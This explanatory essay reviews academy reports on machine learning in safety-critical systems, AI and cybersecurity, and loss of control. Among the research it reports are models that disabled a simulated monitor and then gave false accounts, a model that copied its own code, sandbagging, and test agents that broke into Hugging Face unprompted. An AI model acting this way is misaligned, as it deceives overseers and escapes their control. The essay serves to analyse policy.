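Suppose the bus has a pedestrian detector that makes ten decisions a second and is right 99.9% of the time. It makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and about 36 of them will be wrong if the errors are independent. The engineers cannot tell from this figure alone whether the bus is safe. If the detector mistakes a lamp post for a person, the bus brakes for no reason. If it misses a child for a tenth of a second, the next picture will probably correct the error in time, but if it misses the child for four seconds, the child may die.

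In the Summary, the National Academies compare the 97.0% accuracy of the best image-recognition program with a common requirement of one error in a billion. The comparison is rough because the 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper and counts all mislabelled photographs equally, whereas safety standards usually limit dangerous failures per hour of operation. But the gap is so large that a fairer comparison would probably lead to the same conclusion.

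More data alone will not close the gap. If a detector's error rate halves each time engineers quadruple the data, going from one error in 1,000 to one in a billion would take about 20 halvings, and so roughly a trillion times as much data.

The committee's answer is to design the rest of the system to cope with the errors. The textbook chapter *Safety* similarly advises treating every machine-learned model as an unreliable component. For example, the bus could use radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, as well as a camera. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, all three will miss the same pedestrian only once in a billion times.

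### Why real errors cluster

The failures are often not independent. Two pictures a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in the first will probably miss her in the second. If all 36 errors come in a row, the bus fails to detect her for 3.6 seconds, during which it travels 50 metres at 50 km/h. Bad weather can also impair several sensors at once, so the figure of one in a billion is much too optimistic.

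The National Academies describe a 2018 case in which a self-driving Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

Errors also cluster in particular conditions. Suppose that 99% of the bus's pictures come from ordinary conditions, where the detector is wrong 0.05% of the time, and 1% come from rainy nights, where it is wrong 5% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 99.9%, but in an hour of driving on a rainy night it will make 1,800 errors, compared with an average of 36 an hour overall.

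The National Academies give several reasons for this pattern, besides the gaps in training data that the Air Force study had described. Training tends to favour common cases, because they have more effect on the average. A model may also rely on a coincidence, as when one that was supposed to tell bears from dogs learned to detect snow in the background. Conditions may also change. For example, a program trained on a university hospital's scans may do worse at a hospital for military veterans.

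AI that performs very well in one setting can therefore fail in a slightly different one. The committee describes a drone race in which an AI pilot beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the course a little, human champions won easily.

### Data for rare events

The committee identified ten research gaps, several of them about data. Machine learning researchers usually work with existing data. The committee described a different approach, in which engineers first list scenarios, such as turning across a pedestrian crossing, and decide how accurate the system must be in each one. They can require fewer errors where an error could kill someone. They then collect enough examples of each scenario to reach the required accuracy, even if the scenario rarely occurs.

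Some scenarios are too dangerous to film, so engineers have to simulate them. But a detector trained on simulated children may not work as well with real ones.

The National Academies also want public datasets that include the severity of the possible harm in each scenario. Researchers could use them to compete to reduce risk instead of average error. This is one of the most practical ideas in the agenda, since the public dataset ImageNet led to much of the progress in image recognition.

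### Unfamiliar inputs and monitoring

The hospital bus needs to detect situations it may not be able to handle, and the committee describes two kinds of detector for this. An **operational domain detector** checks whether the bus is in the conditions its engineers designed it for. If they designed it for dry days on the hospital site, the detector might use satellite positioning and a camera, and stop the bus when it starts to snow. A **novelty detector** looks for unfamiliar things within those conditions, such as a new type of mobility scooter.

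Novelty is difficult to detect because models learn only the features they need for their task. A model that learned to tell cars from lorries by their outlines alone may not detect that a lorry's load is on fire. Novelty detectors are also hard to test. Once engineers have collected pictures of burning lorries, they will usually want to train the model on them, after which burning lorries are no longer new to it.

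Engineers can hold back some pictures for testing, but they have to assume that these resemble the unexpected situations the bus will meet later. The National Academies acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption before the bus enters service. This is a serious problem for a safety case, which is supposed to convince a regulator beforehand.

Monitoring is useful only if the system can respond safely. When the bus cannot identify something ahead, it can slow down, turn up its headlights, or leave plenty of room. To do this sensibly, it needs **calibrated** estimates of its own uncertainty. If it is 99% sure of each prediction about where a pedestrian is heading, 99% of those predictions should be correct. But calibration assumes that conditions in service resemble those in the data, so it may be least reliable when something unexpected happens.

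The sponsor's questions included how monitoring could help a system or its operator take fail-safe action. None of the ten research gaps is specifically about monitoring, although work on uncertainty and on testing throughout a system's life would contribute to it.

### Testing and assurance

According to the National Academies, methods for mathematically proving that a neural network meets a requirement work mainly on small networks and simple image datasets, and are orders of magnitude behind the best image-recognition models. The Academies also conclude that it is "not feasible" to scale up existing methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks.

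If the G7 academies meant mathematical proofs when they wrote of "formal safety guarantees" in 2024, the US academy's experts were now reporting that nobody knew how to provide them for the most capable models.

Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, which has its own limits. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that the bus will have fewer than one fatal failure per billion hours. Even if no failures occur and conditions never change, the company would need about three billion hours of test driving, or more than 340,000 years for a single bus.

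Like the Air Force committee, this committee wanted tests of whole systems, not just of models on their own. It suggested something like a driving test, in which a vehicle must demonstrate a set of skills in different light and weather. Test tracks cannot cover every combination, so engineers would also need very accurate computer simulations of the vehicle and its surroundings. They could use these to test rare events thousands of times, but the tests would be only as realistic as the simulations.

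### No call for public trust

The National Academies write that their report "does not advocate for the public to broadly trust" safety-critical systems that use machine learning. The committee preferred to keep people informed about the risks and benefits. By contrast, the Royal Society and other academies had often treated public trust as something governments should protect so that people would adopt AI.

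It also called for manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before broad use, instead of relying on investigations after accidents. Companies would report crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body, and would have to upgrade systems already in use to remove the causes. Aviation already works in a similar way.

This approach to trust is sensible because people who trust a dangerous bus are worse off than people who avoid it. It is also fairly demanding of the industry. The committee wrote that machine learning researchers "appear ready to enter safety-critical domains without carefully examining all the risks", and that this had already led to public use of systems without assurance that they were safe.

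### What the committee meant by "safety"

A footnote in the Summary refers readers to section 1.2.6 for a context note on AI safety, but the online version of chapter 1 has no such note. The explanation is in a box in the Summary.

The committee states that the report is "strictly and entirely" about machine learning in safety-critical systems. It limits "safety" to cases where an AI component could contribute to physical harm to people or property. It calls this a subset of broader AI safety, which it describes as less well defined and commonly associated with trustworthiness, privacy, security, fairness, inequality and ethics. It adds that leaving these concerns out does not mean they don't deserve "urgent and serious consideration".

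The box clearly states what the report covers but gives an incomplete list of what it leaves out. The list omits misuse to build weapons, loss of control and catastrophe, which many people who work on AI safety worry about most. The report would not cover a pandemic or a long power failure that a chatbot helped someone cause, because a chatbot is not a safety-critical system in the committee's sense. Both would cause physical harm, but a reader of the box could easily conclude that the committee had left out only social and ethical dangers.

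The committee mentions existential risks but does not assess them. They appear once, in a chapter 5 list of subjects that draw attention to AI's possible harms.

### Are language models and agents covered?

The committee discussed language models as parts of physical systems. It did not focus on "purely cyber systems (e.g., chatbots)", though it acknowledged that their failure or misuse can also do harm. The table applies the committee's definition to several cases, including some the committee did not discuss.

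| System | Does the study cover it? |
|---|---|
| A camera program in a driverless car | Yes |
| A language model that gives instructions to a robot | Yes, as part of the robot |
| An AI agent that controls part of a power grid | Yes in principle, but the committee does not discuss such agents |
| A chatbot that gives a user false information | No |
| A chatbot that helps a terrorist plan an attack | No |
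| An AI agent that copies itself to other companies' servers | No |

The National Academies warn that people can "jailbreak" a language model by using carefully chosen instructions to get around its safeguards. Developers now build these models into research robots and commercial products, so a jailbreak could cause physical harm. Pappas had co-written a 2024 paper on jailbreaking robots controlled by language models.

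The committee concluded that language models were "not yet ready" for safety-critical applications. They make up facts, tend to tell users what they want to hear, and are too large for anyone to trace why they gave a particular answer. The report reflects what was known in late 2024, so its conclusion applies to the models of that time. Later models are more capable, but that does not by itself make them reliable enough for safety-critical use.

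According to the preface, the committee also left out cybersecurity as a subject, although it discussed some attacks on models. It did not cover the human role in safety, part of which the earlier committee on human-AI teams had studied.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

Some of these methods would work for frontier models with little change. A developer can list hazards before training a model and have a separate team test it. It can also write a safety case, report near misses to an independent body, and repeat the tests after each update. The developer can do all of this without predicting everything a user might ask.

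Other methods depend on a defined operating environment. Engineers can describe the hospital's roads, decide what the bus must recognise, and stop the bus if it leaves those roads. A general-purpose model has no equivalent boundary, since its users may ask for a poem, a diagnosis or a computer program. The National Academies recognise that the range of conditions in which people use foundation models is hard to define. Without a defined range, engineers cannot list every scenario or say which conditions fall outside it.

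Error rates also mean less when someone is trying to cause the error. If a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in a million, an honest user may never see them, but a criminal can search for that prompt and reuse it. Safety engineers consider attacks, but a failure rate such as one in a billion is useful only if an attacker cannot choose when the failure happens.

Loss of control raises a further difficulty for safety cases. If an AI agent, unlike a faulty brake, could tell when its developers were testing it and behaved differently during tests, good test results would be poor evidence that it was safe.

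The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, argues that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical applications will continue to sharply limit its productive impact. That may be right for air traffic control or nuclear power stations, but it is less convincing for programming and office work, where people can often find and correct errors before they do much harm.

Engineers can get around some of these problems by giving a general-purpose model a narrow job. For example, a hospital could use a language model to turn a nurse's spoken request into one of six commands for a delivery robot. A conventional program could reject any other output, and engineers could test all six commands thoroughly. They could then apply most of the committee's methods to the robot. The language model's developer could not apply them to the model as a whole, because it would not know what most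 of its customers used it for.

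## 2026: a rapid US assessment of AI and cybersecurity, under funding pressure

The US committee on safety-critical systems left cybersecurity out of its study. On 24 June 2026, eight months after that study came out, the National Academies published *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, a text of about 30 pages by three authors. It predicts that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the near term, but that defenders could gain the advantage later if governments and companies invest enough.

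### Three authors and a private donor

The text is a rapid expert consultation, so its authors alone are responsible for its content. In the statement of task, the National Academies also ruled out "formal findings, conclusions, recommendations, or policy advice". An official can use the text as a briefing but cannot cite it as the National Academies' advice.

The Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund paid for the consultation through a National Academies initiative for rapid responses to new problems in science, engineering and medicine. The Academies therefore didn't need a federal agency to request and fund it.

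Nadya Bliss runs a national security institute at Arizona State University. Paul England recently retired from Microsoft Research, where he worked on hardware security. Giovanni Vigna is a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and co-founded an anti-malware company. Bliss and colleagues declare no competing interests, although Vigna leads a threat prevention group at Broadcom, which sells security software, according to his biography on the same page. Such a general text would probably not affect Broadcom's finances directly enough to count as a conflict under the rules for consensus studies. But the authors argue for more investment in AI-based defence, so a sentence of explanation would have been useful.

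Five outside experts reviewed a draft. They did not see the final version, and the National Academies did not ask them to endorse it. Five other people, including Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Weinberger of Google, gave advice on the assessment. Song had co-written several of the papers it cites, and two of the reviewers, Hyrum Anderson and Steven Lipner, had each co-written another cited source. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a specialised field, but they make the outside checks a little less independent.

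The evidence was very recent. The latest dated item in the reference list is a Financial Times article of 2 June, three weeks before publication.

### Why attackers gain first

Because an attacker needs to find only one weakness, a defender has to protect everything. Suppose a hospital has 200 devices on its network, each with a 99% chance of having no serious flaws. If the flaws are independent, the chance that none of the devices has a serious flaw is about 13%.

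Attackers had this advantage long before AI. Bliss and colleagues argue that AI increases it because attackers can save more time with AI than defenders can. Suppose a software company announces a flaw in the hospital's computers and, on the same day, releases a patch, a small program that corrects it. Without AI, criminals need 30 days to turn the announcement into a working attack and the hospital needs 20 days to install the patch, so the hospital is safe. With AI, the criminals need two days and the hospital needs 15, so the hospital is exposed for 13 days even though both sides are faster.

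The hospital saves less time because much of its work involves other people. AI can quickly identify the computers that need the patch, but staff still have to check that the patch won't interfere with the infusion pumps, and agree with each ward on a time to restart its computers. The criminals don't have to be so careful. If their first attack fails, they can change it and try again, and an AI agent can do this many times.

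Other research supports the consultation's near-term outlook. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined a benchmark analysis, a literature review and an expert survey. It found that attackers already used AI widely, whereas defenders made limited use of it, especially for repairing flaws. The experts expected AI to keep favouring attackers, though by a gradually shrinking margin. Song co-wrote the paper, so it is not entirely independent of the consultation.

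The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor, gives a later example in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to carry out a widespread attack. This supports Bliss's point that a sophisticated attack no longer requires a sophisticated attacker. But the attacker got in with stolen passwords, on devices with weak passwords and no second login step. Ordinary precautions would probably have stopped much of the attack, whether or not the attacker used AI.

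Two days before the consultation came out, the intelligence agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that AI models capable of serious cyberattacks were only months from being widely available, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. Outside experts replied that the threat was not wholly new, and the agencies mainly recommended familiar measures such as faster patching.

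### Why measurement lags behind

Bliss and colleagues wrote that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend computers, or to track how their abilities change. GAO reported the same gap for generative AI in November 2026.

Testing is difficult partly because a model can give different results each time. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of server in one attempt out of 20 on average, and the attempts are independent. A tester who tries ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing only failures, and might report that the model cannot do it. But a criminal who runs the model 100 times will almost certainly get in.

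The assessment's reference list includes sources on two more difficulties. One is a May 2026 news article reporting that AI had broken every benchmark for autonomous cyber capability. Once several models can do everything in a test, nobody can use it to tell which is the most dangerous. The other is a paper on "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during an evaluation.

Poor measurement matters because governments have begun to base policy on the results. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that directs two US security agencies to use classified tests to decide which models' cyber capabilities warrant special treatment. The order also asks developers, without obliging them, to let the government examine these models for as long as 30 days before they come out. The classified tests may be better than the public ones, but outsiders cannot check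 whether they are.

The authors compare the situation with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when companies connected computers to the internet much faster than they secured them. Companies could show what a new online service did much more easily than they could show that it was secure, so security got less attention. Better software practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance came later, after serious incidents. In Galvin's press release, Bliss concludes from this history that security will continue to lose out unless companies have incentives to provide it.

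The comparison is a good argument for giving companies those incentives early. It is less reassuring about how long the change will take, since the authors note that AI is spreading faster than the internet did and that the US now depends much more on computers.

### Measures that buy time

Bliss and colleagues discuss three ways to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities:

- Developers can control who has access to the most capable models.
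- Governments can restrict exports of the hardware needed to train and run them.
- Developers or governments can limit distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another, usually cheaper, model.

The executive summary has "distribution" in place of "distillation". Restricting distribution is different from preventing distillation, because a company can stop distributing copies of a model and still let customers use it in ways that allow distillation.

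The authors think such measures can buy time but probably won't last. While they were writing, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, at first only to a limited group because of its potentially dangerous capabilities. By early June, Anthropic was planning to expand access to more than 15 countries, according to the Financial Times. Even if Anthropic had never released Mythos, another developer, in the US or abroad, might have built a similar model and let anyone download it, after which nobody could recall the copies. Bliss told ASU News that limiting releases was therefore not enough and that building resilience was much more important.

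Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard paper on AI-enabled terrorism, is more positive about controls. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), he says developers who control all access to a model can combine several safeguards to make it very secure against consistent misuse. He expects a major AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either a model whose developer did not do this or one that anyone can download.

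The two positions are compatible, because access controls can work well as long as downloadable models are much less capable than the best ones. A government deciding how much to rely on controls mainly needs to know how long that gap will last. ASU News asked Bliss how long defences would take to catch up, and she did not give a figure.

The assessment also suggests that financial disclosure rules could make companies' cyber risks more visible, and that critical sectors may need new regulation. It ends by calling "acting responsibly, but acting" the only viable path, which is firm language for a text without recommendations.

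### How defenders could gain the advantage

The assessment's long-term hope is **continuous defence**, in which AI systems would look for flaws, test and install patches, and watch for intruders all the time. The systems would share a picture of the network, so that a clue found by one could immediately help the others. At present, a hospital might hire a company to test its network once a year and then repair what the testers find.

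The hospital could also keep a digital twin, a detailed computer model of its network and equipment, and test each patch on it first. If a patch crashed an infusion pump in the model, no patient would be harmed. If this reduced the time to install a patch from 15 days to one, the hospital would again be ahead of the criminals, who need two days.

The argument for a lasting advantage is that defenders can see their own systems. The hospital can give its AI the network plan, every device's settings and months of records of normal activity, whereas an attacker has to discover these from outside. If both sides have equally good models, the hospital's should be more useful.

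This is plausible, but the authors claim only that it "may" happen. One problem is that an attacker could use the shared picture to find the weakest device. Another is that attackers can target the AI systems, by tampering with a model's training data or hiding misleading instructions in its input. The authors cite a study of whether comments in program code can fool AI security reviewers. They accept that organisations will have to secure their AI as well as use it for security, but a small rural hospital may be unable to afford either.

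Continuous defence also raises the problem of human supervision that the Air Force committees had studied. Suppose the hospital's AI detects an intruder at 3 a.m. If it disconnects the whole network immediately, it may stop the attack, but nurses may lose access to patients' records. If it waits for someone to approve the disconnection, the intruder has more time.

GAO presents 16 policy options, with the opportunities and drawbacks of each. Several would favour caution, including human authorisation for consequential actions by AI and a simpler, predictable system to fall back on. The full set of options makes the report more practical for an official than the consultation, although GAO does not say which to choose.

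### Attacks that nobody ordered

In the consultation, the National Academies asked the authors about people who use AI to attack, people who use it to defend, and weaknesses in AI systems that attackers could exploit. They did not ask about AI agents that attack computer systems without anyone's authorisation, but Bliss and colleagues warn in the introduction that AI agents increase risk, because errors or manipulation by an enemy can spread through automated work.

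In July 2026, within weeks of the assessment's publication, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No criminal was directing them. The Harvard Gazette reported in October that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the US and Australia during the year. A breach can be trivial or serious, so the number doesn't show how much damage the agents did.

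Much of the consultation still applies to such attacks, since a well-patched server is harder for either a person or an AI to break into. The advice to restrict models to trusted users is less useful. It keeps models away from criminals, but the developer of the agents at Hugging Face already had access to them. The incident also complicates the call for better measurement. Testers have to let a model attempt attacks to find out how capable it is, and if they do not contain it properly, it can attack real systems during the test.

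The intrusion fits part of the definition of loss of control, because the agents acted outside human direction. Whether people could readily stop them is more debatable. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it identified them, but by then the attack was over.

On 1 September OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. This supports the view in the assessment that such capabilities were advancing quickly. It also illustrates the assessment's point about measurement, because OpenAI defines the level itself and no accepted scale exists for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

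A text from June could not have covered events in July and September. Those events strengthened the case Bliss had already made to ASU News that, at least for now, AI needs continuous rapid assessment as well as longer studies.

### Fewer contracts and fewer staff

The National Academies were shrinking when they published the consultation. The National Research Council, the arm that runs their studies, had lost more than 50 federal contracts by late 2025. It cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000 and replaced its five programme divisions with two centres that have fewer boards and committees. These details come from *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (Zhang, 2026), an article for the American Institute of Physics.

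The council's spending fell by 8%, from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025. Spending on the direct work that produces reports, such as committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14%, while money that the council mainly passes on to others, for example as fellowships, rose by 12%. The council spent 27% less money from the National Science Foundation and 20% less from NASA, but 10% more from the Department of Energy.

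A spokesperson for the National Academies cautioned that the drop in spending "should not be interpreted as a measure" of the federal awards the government had terminated, or of new awards. Many awards last several years, so spending in 2025 partly reflects earlier awards. The caveat is reasonable but not reassuring, because some effects of the lost contracts may not appear until later years.

The National Academy of Sciences was not close to running out of money. It had a $3.6 million surplus in 2025, after a hiring freeze, higher donations and an increase in membership dues, which brought in almost four times as much as in 2024.

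President Trump and other Republicans posed a more serious threat. By August 2026 they had proposed ending all federal funding for the National Academies, citing alleged conflicts of interest on climate panels. That month the National Academies hired a lobbying firm led by Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who has co-written a forthcoming book about the academy, told Zhang that the scale of the contract cancellations was unprecedented.

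Private money could relieve some of the funding pressure. A foundation paid for the study of safety-critical systems, and the Needleman fund paid for the consultation. But Randy Schekman, who chairs a current National Academies study, said that staff shortages and other cutbacks were affecting even work funded largely by private money. If donors replaced federal agencies as funders, they would also have more influence over which questions the National Academies study.

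Federal agencies were still asking about AI. The National Science Foundation requested a meeting on research priorities for protecting AI systems from attack, and the National Academies scheduled it for 20 and 21 April 2026. Their agenda is in *Securing AI Systems* (2026).

### The autumn of 2026

On 24 September the National Academies published William Kearney's account of their work on AI, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (2026). Kearney acknowledged that worries about the newest models had been dominating the headlines, and claimed that the institution had been "at the forefront" of efforts to understand what advances in AI mean for researchers and society. He gave four main examples: the 2024 editorial on AI in research, a 2025 report on the future of work, the study of AI and biology, and the cybersecurity consultation.

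The last two deal with serious misuse, so the claim has some basis. But none of the four is mainly about AI systems that act outside human control, the subject of many of the headlines. Kearney also leaves out the study of machine learning in safety-critical systems, which is odd because the article's title includes the word "safety". Neil Shubin, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, said the institution was continually looking for opportunities to explore how people could pursue AI safely, but he did not announce a new study.

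The National Academies also scheduled a workshop on AI in the electricity system for 26 and 27 October. According to the draft agenda in *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026), participants would discuss whether it was realistic to let AI agents run a power grid on their own, and how this would affect reliability. Letting AI agents run a grid is close to a case that the committee on safety-critical systems had not examined.

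In November, the White House said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI's general risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The president appoints the council's members, so it is less independent of the government than a National Academies committee would be.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre had meanwhile stopped publishing its research. It had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The National Academies' biology committee had wanted the centre's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, to help monitor dangerous capabilities. The centre could also have helped develop the public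 measurements that Bliss and her co-authors found lacking.

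## Why academies have said little about catastrophic risk and loss of control

Kearney's list of the National Academies' work on AI has little on loss of control, and most academy documents on AI since 2017 also have little on it.

### What the documents cover

The table is based on each document's scope, main findings and recommendations. "No" means that the subject appears in none of these, although a long report may still mention it in passing.

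| Document | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control | Recommendations on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society on machine learning (2017) | No | One general sentence on controlling systems | None |
| Australian academies on AI (2019) | Autonomous weapons, briefly | No | None |
| G7 academies on AI (2019) | Autonomous weapons | Only systems that drift as they learn | A UN body should consider limits on weapons; people should monitor drift |
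| National Academies on human-AI teams (2022) | No | Only supervision of systems that fail by accident | Research on supervision |
| Canadian council on AI in science (2022) | No | No | None; the council never makes any |
| National Academies on testing military AI (2023) | No | No; artificial general intelligence out of scope | None |
| Four UK academies after the Bletchley summit (2023) | Perhaps, under "existential risk" | Perhaps, under "existential risk" | Systems to reduce longer-term concerns |
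| SAPEA on AI in science (2024) | Briefly | No | An EU institute, as a policy option |
| Royal Society on AI in science (2024) | Briefly | No; artificial general intelligence out of scope | Study the risks in each field; test models before release |
| G7 academies on AI (2024) | Misuse of powerful systems | One sentence | Secure the systems; formal safety guarantees |
| Leopoldina discussion paper (2024) | No | As a question of legal responsibility | None |
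| National Academies on AI and biology (2025) | In detail | No | Monitoring, data and safeguards |
| National Academies on safety-critical systems (2025) | No | No | None; the task ruled them out |
| National Academies on cybersecurity (2026) | Cyberattacks | A warning that agents' errors can spread | None; the task ruled them out |

Academies have written more about misuse since 2024, and one committee, on AI and biology, examined it in depth. They have written much less about loss of control, and only the G7 academies clearly asked for action on it, in their short 2024 statement. The G20 academies' AI task force went further, but only in a chair's summary. None of the long reports, which had room to present evidence, examines how people might lose control of an AI system or what they could do about it.

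### What the two expert panels found

Bengio and colleagues give loss of control about eight pages of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. They define it narrowly, as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three things would have to come together. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run its computers:

- The agent would need the ability to hide what it was doing and keep running after someone tried to switch it off.
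- It would need a tendency to use that ability, for example because its training had rewarded it for keeping the computers running whatever happened.
- The company would have to give it enough access, such as administrator passwords and a budget for renting more computers.

The tendency can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a different goal from the one they intended, but both goals led to the same behavior during training.

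Laboratory studies also gave some evidence for the abilities. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they often lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control in this sense, but that managing the risk could require a lot of preparation.

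They left out "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making important decisions themselves. Academies have contributed more on this subject. The National Academies' work on human-AI teams explains in detail how supervisors lose skills and become less attentive.

The United Nations panel was more worried in July, writing that the risk grows significantly as people give AI agents more freedom to act, and that current methods of oversight cannot manage it adequately. One reason is that a model may detect a safety test and hide what it can do. The panel found growing evidence that agents sometimes don't follow their instructions, and "no scientific guarantees" that they will.

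On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. The panel gives two readings of the incident. The simpler is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

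Part of the change since February comes from a broader definition of loss of control. In the brief, the term means that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The Hugging Face attack comes close to that. It does not meet the narrower February definition, because regaining control was possible and, as far as anyone has shown, not extremely costly.

Still, both panels assessed the subject and explained their reasoning. Neither can recommend policy. Most academies can, but they have not done the assessment.

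### Reasons that appear in the documents

The best-documented reason in the US is the statement of task, which defines what a study covers and leaves the committee little room to add topics. The National Academies excluded artificial general intelligence from the study of Air Force testing and general chatbots from most of the biology study. The task for the cybersecurity study covered people who attack with AI, not AI agents that attack without orders.

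Mandates can also limit what expert panels outside the academies cover. The General Assembly restricted the United Nations panel to civilian uses of AI, so it does not cover military AI. The panel covers loss of control because its mandate is broad enough to include it, not because such panels are naturally bolder than academies.

The Royal Society, however, began its 2017 study on its own initiative, and in 2024 it decided for itself to leave out artificial general intelligence, so the statement of task cannot explain its silence on catastrophic risk and loss of control.

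The US study of safety-critical systems is evidence against the explanation that academies ignored catastrophic risks from AI mainly because their sponsors were not interested. Open Philanthropy, which also funds research on these risks, paid for the study, but the committee still did not cover them.

The National Academies committee defined harm broadly enough to include catastrophes. In chapter 1, they count rare ones, such as a nuclear meltdown, among the risks that safety engineers deal with. But the study was about machines such as cars and aircraft, not chatbots.

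Open Philanthropy may have wanted a narrower technical study because engineers could use the results sooner, or because it hoped the methods would later help with frontier models. Both explanations are guesses, but the case does show that a sponsor's worry about a risk is not enough to get it studied unless someone also writes it into the statement of task.

Some academy leaders and authors also wrote that the subject was a distraction. Adrian Smith, then president of the Royal Society, wanted people to separate reality from hype. The Leopoldina's discussion paper, written by three people, listed the end of humanity among its "pseudo debates". This is direct evidence of a motive, but only for four people. The UK academies, including Smith's own, called the longer-term concerns important in their joint statement.

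### Explanations that rest on inference

The National Academies' rules against advocacy and unsupported claims might discourage a committee from writing about a risk that nobody has measured, but they do not forbid it. A committee could write that it cannot estimate the chance of losing control and list the test results that would worry it. The biology committee took a very similar approach with its "if-then" strategy. A workshop would have been even easier because the speakers would not have had to agree.

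To prove that the rules are why academies have said little, someone would have to find a proposal that the governing board rejected or a passage that reviewers removed. Reviewers' comments are confidential, so this evidence may never become public.

Much of the evidence about these risks is held inside companies. The United Nations panel reports that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. These firms mostly design their own safety tests. Government experts mainly see the results that the firms choose to share, and an academy committee would probably see even less.

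The lack of experimental evidence was a serious obstacle at first. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility of losing control of machines decades ago, but for a long time there were mainly arguments to review and few experiments. This is a weaker excuse now. Bengio and colleagues drew on published tests by companies, independent evaluators and the UK AI Security Institute, which provided enough evidence for a useful review, though not enough to settle the question.

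Academies have applied conflict-of-interest rules flexibly enough for people from Microsoft, IBM and DeepMind to help write their reports. If the rules excluded everyone who works for an AI company, committees would lack people who know frontier models well.

Many experts on loss of control do not work for these companies. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, both work at universities. An academy could have filled a committee with such experts, though some might have had to declare grants.

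According to Bengio and colleagues, experts disagree about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and how people will use it. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never be able to cause it, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year if companies did not spend more time on safeguards. Other experts still disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is and when it could happen.

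A balanced committee would therefore have struggled to agree on a probability, but it could still have agreed on a description of the dispute, as Bengio's writers did. The G7 statement contains the strongest sentence on human control, even though every academy had to accept it, which should have made it the most cautious text. Disagreement is a better explanation for that sentence's vagueness than for the lack of anything similar in the long reports.

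**Academies have an interest in promoting AI.** They speak for scientists, many of whom want more computing power, more data and better access to AI. SAPEA examined how to speed up the use of AI in research. Even the committee on safety-critical systems called for a "bold effort", modelled on an earlier US research programme, to integrate AI into machines that act in the physical world.

That committee also refused to tell the public to trust such machines, so an interest in AI does not stop people from criticising it. The interest more likely influences which questions academies choose. An academy that wants better AI tools for its members may think of access before control, though no document proves this.

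**Political pressure** is a poor explanation for most of the period, because in 2023 politicians were asking for more work on severe risks. The UK government made these risks the main subject of the Bletchley summit, and President Biden ordered the biology study. The National Academies came under heavy pressure starting in 2025, after most of the documents in the table had appeared or were well under way. The attacks were mainly about climate science, but an institution losing contracts may hesitate to start another argument, so the pressure could affect its next AI studies more than it affected past ones.

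Academies have said little recently partly because the *International AI Safety Report* already reviews the research, and it would be wasteful for every academy to review the same experiments. The G7 academies cited its first edition in their 2025 statement on advanced technologies and data security, and the Royal Society was a reviewer of the second. The report first came out in January 2025, so it doesn't explain why academies said little before then.

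It also justifies skipping only the evidence review. Academies could have taken the evidence in the panels' reports as given and added the recommendations that the panels were not allowed to make, as the EU's Chief Scientific Advisors do with SAPEA's reviews.

### When the US academy wrote about speculative hazards

The US National Academy of Sciences has dealt with dangers that nobody had yet seen. Three cases show how much evidence it needed.

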